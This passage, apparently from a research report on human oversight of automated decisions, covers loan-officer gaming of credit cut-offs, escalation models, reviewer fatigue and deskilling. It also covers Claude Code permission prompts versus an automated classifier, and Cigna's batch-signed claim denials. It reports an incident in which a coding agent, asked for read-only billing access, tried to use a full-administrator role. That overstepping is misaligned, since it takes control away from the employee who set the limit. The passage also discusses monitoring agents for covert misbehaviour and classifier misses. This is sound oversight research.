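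Across the bank, officers made 442,255 attempts on 242,011 applications. The clearest evidence that they were aiming at the cut-off comes from January 2009, when the bank moved it from 14 to 11. Officers had averaged 1.93 attempts on applications first rated 12, which passed under the old cut-off. The average rose to 2.76 once a 12 meant refusal. It hardly changed for applications first rated 10 or better.

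Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default but the later change in it did not. Some officers may have been correcting mistakes, but if that were all they were doing, the corrected ratings should have predicted defaults better. Among loans that only just passed under the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. The number of attempts made little difference for loans well clear of the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, or made them by lowering the figures for the customer's debts and costs.

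The practice reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It was widespread, and officers who were behind on their lending did more of it towards the end of the year.

#### Why a fixed cut-off invites this

When this program refused an application, the officer could try again at once, and another attempt took about a minute. If that minute is worth €1 and the bonus is €100, trying again is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%, compared with 40% for the mortgage officer at the start of this section. The program always gave the same result for the same figures, so an officer could find out exactly how much debt to leave out. A human reviewer who had just seen €23,000 changed to €10,000 would probably ask why.

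Because people can try again, a test of the program can also exaggerate its catch rate. About 16% of the bank's applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last. Suppose a program in the running example stops 180 of the 200 harmful requests on the first attempt, and the submitters later get 16% of those through. About 49 harmful requests then pass instead of 20, and the catch rate falls from 90% to about 76%, even though the program judges the figures it receives as accurately as before.

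#### Remedies

The bank could stop paying people for volume. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that did the opposite and moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31% more loans, and default rates rose by 28%. About 10% of the loans made under the new scheme probably lost money. A bank that returned to fixed salaries would probably give up some profitable loans along with the unprofitable ones.

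Berg and colleagues also propose detecting false data, which the bank needs to do if it keeps paying officers by volume. The bank already checked a random sample of documents after lending, but this had not stopped the practice. Its main systems deleted every attempt except the last. A rarely used risk system kept them all, generally without the officers' knowledge, and the bank could have used those records to check first the loans that passed after several quick changes.

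Another option is to stop relying on officers to enter the data. Between the first attempt and the last, the parts of the rating that came from the credit bureau or the customer's account history barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from the income, costs, assets and debts that officers typed in. Officers needed a document to add income, but they could hide a debt by leaving it out. A bank could make debts harder to hide by getting the figures from the credit bureau where possible.

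The bank could also base its decision on the first rating, since that was the one that predicted default. But this would penalise honest typing errors, and it might not work for long. The first ratings were reliable partly because officers had no reason to falsify them. If only the first attempt counted, some officers would work out which figures would pass before entering any. Keeping the cut-off secret might not work for long either, because officers would soon learn it from the applications that failed.

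### When automated approval does as well or better

Elsewhere, automated lending has performed as well as human lending or better. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) found in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that credit scoring raised a car-loan company's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. The company gained about as much from offering larger loans to safer borrowers as from screening out risky ones.

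The best direct comparison comes from another US car lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a rollout in which the lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to a program or a human underwriter, leading to about 140,000 loans. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. Part of the extra profit came from interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher, which makes the lower default rate more striking.

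On simple, low-risk loans, the program and the human underwriters did about equally well. The program did better on complicated and risky loans, which people often want to reserve for human judgement. Its advantage was also larger where underwriters had the most to gain by bending the rules. The lender placed restrictions on risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and human-approved loans clustered just below that limit. Three years later, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the program's loans than for the human-approved ones. A fixed cut-off can therefore distort the decisions of human approvers too.

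These results are compatible with those from the European banks because the lenders differed in who gained from an approval and who controlled the data. The car lender's underwriters earned commission and had to outbid other lenders, so they had a reason to offer risky borrowers good terms. Automation took the decision away from them, and the lender verified the borrower's details before paying for the loan. At the consumer-loan bank, a program made the decision, but people who profited from approvals still typed in the figures. The mortgage bank improved its results by adding a person who gained nothing from approving a loan.

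People can still contribute when they know things the program does not. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment, run with a credit-scoring company, on 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Costello sat on the company's advisory board. All the firms received a recommended credit limit for each customer. A random half also received a slider for adjusting the limit and were told to use it to reflect private information.

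The firms with the slider had better results overall, but the improvement came entirely from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the adjustments made no detectable difference to credit risk. When several sellers competed for the same customer, firms with the slider took on worse risks but also won more orders. They may have been willing to accept some late payments in return for sales, whereas the program was only meant to predict who would pay on time.

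The experiment covered only about three months of adjustments, and firms without the slider could still depart from the recommendation to some extent. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a small-business lender. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when a decision drew on more information that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

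## Which cases still reach a person: escalation under automation

People contribute most to a program's decisions when they have information it lacks, but they can do this only for the cases they see. Organisations faced a similar problem long before software, because senior staff never had time to read everything. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why a hierarchy is a natural solution. Junior staff learn to solve the most common and easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. A firm could instead send each problem straight to whoever knows the answer, but it is often hard to tell who that is until somebody has tried to solve it.

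Let F be the share of cases that junior staff settle themselves. Let h be the time a senior person spends on each escalated case, as a fraction of the time a junior spends on a case. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, write the limit on the senior person's time as h × n × (1 − F) = 1. One senior can therefore support n juniors, where

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

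The number of juniors one senior can support is called the span of control. If h is 0.25 and juniors settle 80% of cases, the span is 20. If software helps them settle 95%, it rises to 80.

That fourfold increase holds only if the remaining cases take no longer than before. Software will probably clear the easier cases first, so the average escalated case will be harder. If each takes twice as long, the span is 40, and if each takes four times as long, it is back to 20.

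In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted this kind of model to data on US lawyers' earnings and firms. They estimated that passing harder problems up a hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30%. This estimate depends on the model being roughly right, but the data were generally consistent with the model's main predictions.

### Putting AI into the hierarchy

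*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models AI agents that can either work on cases or answer questions about them. If the agents are about as capable as junior staff, they take over routine cases and some juniors move up to handling exceptions. If they are as capable as senior staff, they answer juniors' questions, and the least knowledgeable seniors move back to routine work.

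The more capable AI widens the span of every senior who stays in that role, but the less capable AI can narrow it. In the model, the most knowledgeable seniors stop supervising the best juniors and instead supervise AI agents that settle fewer cases. With h at 0.25, a senior could support 40 juniors who each settle 90% of their cases, but only 20 AI agents that each settle 80%. The firm may still prefer the agents because they are cheap. The people who remain juniors then have to take their questions to less knowledgeable seniors.

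Ide and Talamàs assume that whoever cannot settle a case finds this out and can ask for help. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, instead model an AI whose wrong answers look just like its right ones to anyone without the relevant expertise. When this AI takes over junior work, the firm has juniors check every answer. If a junior takes one unit of time to handle a case without AI, the junior time needed per case becomes

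(1 − a) + a(v + e × w)

where a is the share of cases the AI handles, v the time to check an answer, e the AI's error rate and w the time to redo a wrong answer. Suppose the AI handles 80% of cases and gets 10% of those wrong, checking takes 0.5 units and redoing takes 0.8. The firm still needs about 66% of the junior time it used before.

In this model, the span of control first narrows and then widens as the AI improves. At first the firm needs fewer juniors but about as many seniors. Later it hires juniors who know more and escalate less. A firm that cuts its senior staff as soon as it adopts AI may therefore build up a backlog of exceptions. The model optimistically assumes that the juniors' checks catch every AI error.

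*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) proves that AI can lead to fewer layers of management and wider spans of control. The proof requires that the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also leaves out how staff escalate exceptions, which is where the cost of removing a layer would probably appear.

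### When a case is worth a person's time

These models describe how many cases reach senior staff, but an organisation also needs a rule for deciding which ones. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the loss if it is approved, c the reviewer's catch rate and k the cost of a review. Approving the request unread has an expected cost of pL. Sending it to a reviewer costs pL(1 − c) + k, because the reviewer misses some harmful requests and has to be paid. The organisation should therefore send the request to a person when

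p × L × c > k

For a loss of £50,000, a catch rate of 60% and a review cost of £30, the threshold is 30 / (50,000 × 0.6), or 0.1%. A person should read the request if the chance that it is harmful is above one in a thousand. If the loss is £500, the threshold rises to 10%. An organisation that applies the same probability threshold to every amount will read too many small requests or too few large ones.

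A reviewer can also reject a sound request. If the reviewer rejects 5% of sound requests and each such rejection costs £400, this adds about £20 to the cost of a review and raises the threshold to about 0.17%.

The catch rate matters because a case that is difficult for the program can be just as difficult for the reviewer. According to Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, older methods escalated a case whenever the program's confidence was low. Newer "learning to defer" methods also estimate how likely a person is to get the case right. Alves and colleagues' version accounts for the different costs of the two kinds of error and for how many cases each reviewer can handle. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

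If more cases exceed the threshold than the staff can read, the organisation has to raise the threshold until they can read every case above it. It should send staff the cases where a review prevents the most expected loss per minute of staff time. Alves and colleagues also argue against training a program to concentrate on the cases it will decide itself. When staff are away, such a program would have to decide the cases it handles worst.

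The threshold rule also needs a good estimate of p, which is hard to get when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that a group of requests has a risk below 0.1%, an organisation would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. Few organisations will have that many recent, checked cases for each kind of request.

Even a fairly accurate program can overload its reviewers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. At £30 each, reviewing them would cost £300,000. If there were only 100 harmful actions for every million harmless ones, at least 99% of the alarms would be false.

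### Errors that the program does not recognise

The main weakness of this kind of escalation is that the program sends people only the cases it recognises as doubtful. When it gives a harmful request a very low score, nobody sees the request. The catch rate for the whole arrangement is

share of harmful requests escalated × reviewer's catch rate

Suppose that, of the 200 harmful requests in the running example, the program escalates 150 and approves 50 that look safe. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 150 stops 105, so 95 harmful requests get through. If the same reviewer had read all 10,000 requests, 60 would have got through. Even a perfect reviewer could not stop the 50 that the program approved.

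The arrangement may still be worthwhile. If the program also escalates 500 sound requests, the reviewer reads 650 requests instead of 10,000 and wrongly refuses 25 sound ones instead of 490. At £30 a review, the organisation saves about £280,000 a month and approves 35 more harmful requests. Even without counting the benefit of fewer wrong refusals, it saves more than it loses if an approved harmful request costs less than about £8,000 on average.

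Lowering the threshold helps if the missed requests scored just below it. But some harmful requests may score lower than most sound ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model rate the risk of 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software. A threshold low enough to escalate every dangerous action also escalated nearly all the safe ones. Turan deliberately chose mostly hard cases, so a program should do better on ordinary requests.

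Escalating only the cases where several models disagree would also miss some errors, because they can all agree on a wrong answer, as Kohli's nine models sometimes did.

People also make confident errors. Citibank's three approvers never doubted the Revlon payment, so none of them saw a reason to ask for help. In Garicano's model, juniors escalate only the problems they know they cannot solve. This limitation is more serious when one program replaces many juniors, because a mistake that one clerk would have made and another would have questioned can now affect every similar request.

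Reviewers' decisions on escalated cases show how many of the program's alarms were false, but not which problems it missed. If reviewers approve nearly everything the program sends them, managers may conclude that it is too cautious and raise the threshold for escalation without knowing how much it already misses. As Jarmak notes, finding the misses requires people to check some of the cases the program did not flag, which is one purpose of random audits. Those checks should include the kinds of case where the program is most likely to fail, since a sample of easy cases would make it look better than it is.

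### What goes with the junior reviewer

A junior reviewer can escalate a case for reasons that no rule covers. Suppose an invoice for forty chairs matches the order and the receiving report, but the reviewer knows that only twelve people work in the office that ordered them. A program that compares the three documents would approve the payment.

The organisation could give the program staffing figures, if someone thought to include them. Ide and Talamàs point out that AI can also pick up patterns that people cannot put into words, so people are not the only ones who can detect that something looks odd. But the program can use only the information it receives, while a clerk may have noticed something when walking past the office that morning. Clerks' hunches can also be wrong or prejudiced, and each mistaken one delays or blocks a sound request.

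The clerk can also ask a colleague whether the firm has used this supplier before. The question takes a minute and may settle the matter without anyone recording an escalation. Seniors in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model similarly answer a question so that the junior can finish the case. A fraud program with two thresholds can only approve a case, block it or send the whole case to a reviewer, who then has to work out what a clerk would have explained in a sentence. This is another reason the time per escalated case, h, may rise after automation.

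A well-designed escalation message can replace part of that explanation. Jarmak recommends that it state what is at stake, ask a question the reviewer can answer in one line, list the options, give a recommendation and explain why the system cannot decide. Someone with the power to refuse must be responsible for answering. Otherwise the message may go unread, as alerts did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The organisation also has to decide what waits for the answer. If a doubtful invoice is paid before the reviewer answers, a refusal comes too late, but stopping all payments because of it would delay many sound ones. These recommendations draw partly on Jarmak's own systems, and Jarmak has not measured whether they save reviewers' attention.

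#### Where the next senior reviewers come from

Junior work also trains future seniors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the loss of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts cannot fully put into words. Novices acquire it by working alongside an expert, and later train other novices. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but it can slow later growth because the best experts need fewer novices. This can happen even if every novice still finds a job, since some will learn from weaker experts.

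Automation can also spread experts' skills faster, if it saves them enough supervision time to take on more work and more novices. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but there is little direct evidence on whether the technology has changed who novices learn from.

Senior people may also lose skill, because a reviewer who sees only unusual cases can lose touch with what ordinary ones look like. Jarmak takes this concern from Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial process control, and notes that applying it to people who oversee software agents is an analogy nobody has tested with measurements.

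### When more escalation makes decisions worse

One response to confident errors is to escalate far more cases. This would work if reviewers read the five-hundredth case as carefully as the fifth. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) say in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most earlier research on learning to defer assumed reviewers stay this consistent.

The FALCON method uses a simulated reviewer who improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to the workload. In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after five cases, drops to 85% after about 38 and then falls towards 70%. FALCON learns to consider the difficulty of a case and the reviewer's workload, so it might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but let the program decide an equally hard one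 later.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of images and generally got more accurate results than earlier methods at the same level of escalation. Sharing the work between the program and the reviewer also worked better than giving it all to either one. The reviewers were simulated and recovered only between sessions, so the tests did not show how much a break during a session would help.

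Turan applies the same idea to people who approve a coding agent's actions, again in a simulation. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has checked so far and C is the number they can check before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th check. The chance falls to 80% by the 35th check and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

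Turan then varied the threshold for escalation across the 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation, because the program approves dangerous actions itself if it escalates too little, and the tired reviewer approves them if it escalates too much. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of dangerous actions. Choosing the best escalation rate reduces this to 42%, doubling the capacity while still escalating everything reduces it to 39%, and doing both reduces it to 22%.

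The peak follows largely from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse after a certain number of checks, as Turan acknowledges. An organisation cannot learn from a simulation how quickly its approvers tire, and the safest rates of 64% to 72% would not apply to a typical payments office. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, compared with 2% of requests in the running example. The labels were also one person's judgement. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority view matched Turan's label only 74% of the time.

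Some evidence for selective escalation comes from outside these simulations. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues on monitoring AI agents for covert misbehaviour. Escalating selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This was one comparison in an artificial setting, and the advantage might differ at another false-alarm rate.

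Fatigue also changes the threshold rule, because a needless escalation can cost much more than the £30 review. Suppose a reviewer in Turan's model is already past capacity and ten harmful requests are still to come. One extra case reduces the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, so on average another 0.2 harmful requests get through. At £50,000 each, the expected loss is £10,000. The organisation could reduce this loss by having reviewers read the riskiest cases first, or by sharing the queue among more people.

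## The person who still has to approve

Turan's simulated reviewers catch every error at first but miss more as they tire. Real approvers may miss most errors from the start if a program prepares each decision and is nearly always right. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this happens to the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automated the plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable, but left those same operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate, mostly watching the machinery and taking over when it failed.

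### Watching for rare errors

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on something for only about half an hour if very little happens. A traditional remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approvers can likewise sign a form without noticing what it says.

A good screening program makes harmful requests rarer among those the human reviewer sees. In the running example, 2% of requests are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 100 a day sees about two harmful ones every day. If a program screens the requests first and catches 90% of the harmful ones, only 20 of the 9,624 requests it passes are harmful, and the reviewer sees one about every five working days. If the program catches 99%, the reviewer sees one about every ten weeks.

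Even with the weaker program, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time. It might take months for anyone to discover the few mistakes, and the reviewer might never hear about them. Conscientious people can develop automation bias too, because almost every case they check is fine.

Bainbridge also pointed out that an organisation installs a program because it decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check it. The person cannot follow the program's calculations as they happen and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. For a proper check, the program would have to use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow, which may be less efficient. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators had to check the computer as well as make every decision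 themselves.

### Losing context and skill

Before automation, operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation. An approver who opens a single case from a program's queue is similarly unprepared.

Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

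Recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Whether the software was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

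In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The rate fell at all four clinics.

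Something other than the software may have caused part of this fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients. Examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading, that trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors who have come to rely on it.

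A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error allows for a modest decline but not one as large as in Poland, though the two studies counted different things.

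The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, it would be closer to a habit of relying on help than to a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

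*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. One study is too little evidence to assume that approvers generally lose their skills. But the doctors in both studies still did whole examinations themselves. Someone who only confirms a program's proposals gets less practice and may lose more skill.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

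Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users would catch.

Anthropic tested that with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

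Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the agent's dangerous command. Auto mode, a program that checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

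Fatigue accounts for little of the testers' poor performance. If they had all done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Shorter sessions and more breaks would not have solved the problem. (Testers who got as far as 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by approving faster.)

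The testers would also have added very little as a second layer of review. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. A developer who might wipe out an employer's database could well read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

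Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

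This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. Anthropic does not give the actual flagging rates.

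Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already removed some or all of the checks, by bypassing permission prompts or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Without an automated check, those sessions would realistically have no check.

### Why people read plans more closely

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but did not test that explanation. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

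Still, users have understandable reasons to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, when it is easy to change and the user is thinking about what they want. The user also knows things about the goal that the agent doesn't. A permission prompt interrupts the work, and it may be one of hundreds. The command can be hard to interpret, and the user may have forgotten which part of the task it belongs to.

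Organisations could ask people to approve the few decisions that depend on what those people know or want, and have a program check the many steps that follow. With payments, for example, a manager who approves an order for forty chairs is better placed to ask why an office of twelve people needs them than a clerk who receives the invoice a month later.

An agent with a good plan can still take bad actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But in one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and an agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The employee could have approved a plan to "set up billing access" without seeing anything wrong.

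Someone or something therefore has to compare the actions with the plan. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes at once. This lets the user see how the changes fit together, but it only suits work that the user can still undo.

### Signing denials in batches

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two match Cigna's list, the company pays automatically. If they don't, a Cigna doctor has to sign the denial. The signature is supposed to protect patients from having valid claims rejected.

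In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. Internal records showed an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

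The speed of these reviews also affected how many claims Cigna refused. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would probably have cost more than the denials saved. The cost of ordinary reviews had therefore protected patients from some refusals, but it had also led Cigna to pay for tests it considered unnecessary.

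Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Its page about the process says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna also says the system only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a doctor reviews each remaining claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. These figures don't measure how carefully the doctors read the claims they denied.

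After policyholders in California sued Cigna in 2023, the company's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. Even if the doctors did, the program had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with Cigna's policy, so a doctor who looked at little else would seldom have had grounds to disagree. A doctor who opened the patient's file might have found a reason for the test that wasn't in the codes.

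In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because its doctors used the program. The judge disagreed, writing that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim to the benefits themselves, along with three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. At that stage he was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible.

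By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Helping the approver or replacing them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Users have to do their own task while checking the agent's work, and the agent produces information faster than they can read it, so they begin to approve out of habit. As they do less of the underlying work, they also lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is preliminary or self-reported.

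Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents partly on whether users approve the agents' actions. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

They propose six groups of remedies:

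| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important decisions | Approvers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Choosing what needs approval | The organisation sets limits within which the agent acts alone, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the reviews | Managers look for falling review times or plant known errors to see who catches them |
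| Training | Approvers regularly do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect |
| Workload | Approvers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long sessions |
| Roles | Approvers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no volume targets |

Several of these measures resemble ones that work elsewhere, or should. Asking approvers to record their own view first is like having a second nurse do an independent double check. It prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen, but takes almost as long as deciding the case from scratch. Berg's mortgage bank used another of these measures when it separated its risk managers from anyone who gained by an approval. Cigna's monthly scorecards, by contrast, gave doctors a reason to hurry.

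Planting errors would let an organisation measure an approver's catch rate directly, something it can rarely do, and would also make errors less rare. But measuring a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 planted requests, or four months at one per working day. The organisation also needs a reliable way to stop the planted requests that approvers let through. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Telling approvers in advance that some cases are tests might reduce that problem, but the tests could still come to feel like surveillance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge for monitoring in general.

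They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also reject the idea that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on users' preferences may not correct the problem when users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

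The opposing view is that a good classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, should replace the tired human. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier. A fast first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second check reconsiders only the flagged actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%.

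The complete system also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes without meaning that it could overwrite the version history. The user has an advantage over the classifier in such cases because they know what they meant.

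Both sides agree that people who approve single commands all day do it badly. Anthropic's 1,053 testers worked under the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so the experiment does not show how well people would do with better support. But to match auto mode in the experiment, they would need to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did.

The two approaches can be combined. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for whatever needs no judgement, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress.

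Automating routine approvals leaves people with fewer and more important cases, so they will be out of practice when one arrives. For plant operators, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. An organisation could have its approvers decide a few ordinary cases each week without seeing the program's recommendation. Comparing their decisions with the program's would also reveal some of the approvers' mistakes and some of the program's.

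## When appeals replace checks made before the decision

Some organisations have no approver for certain decisions and rely on the people affected to report mistakes. A program refuses someone a payment or bills them for a debt, the decision takes effect, and staff review it only if that person appeals. This saves a lot of staff time, but the people who now have to find the errors may not understand the rules or even know about the decision.

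### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an organisation makes W wrong decisions, people appeal against a share a of them, and a share s of those appeals succeeds. The number of wrong decisions that stand is

W × (1 − a × s)

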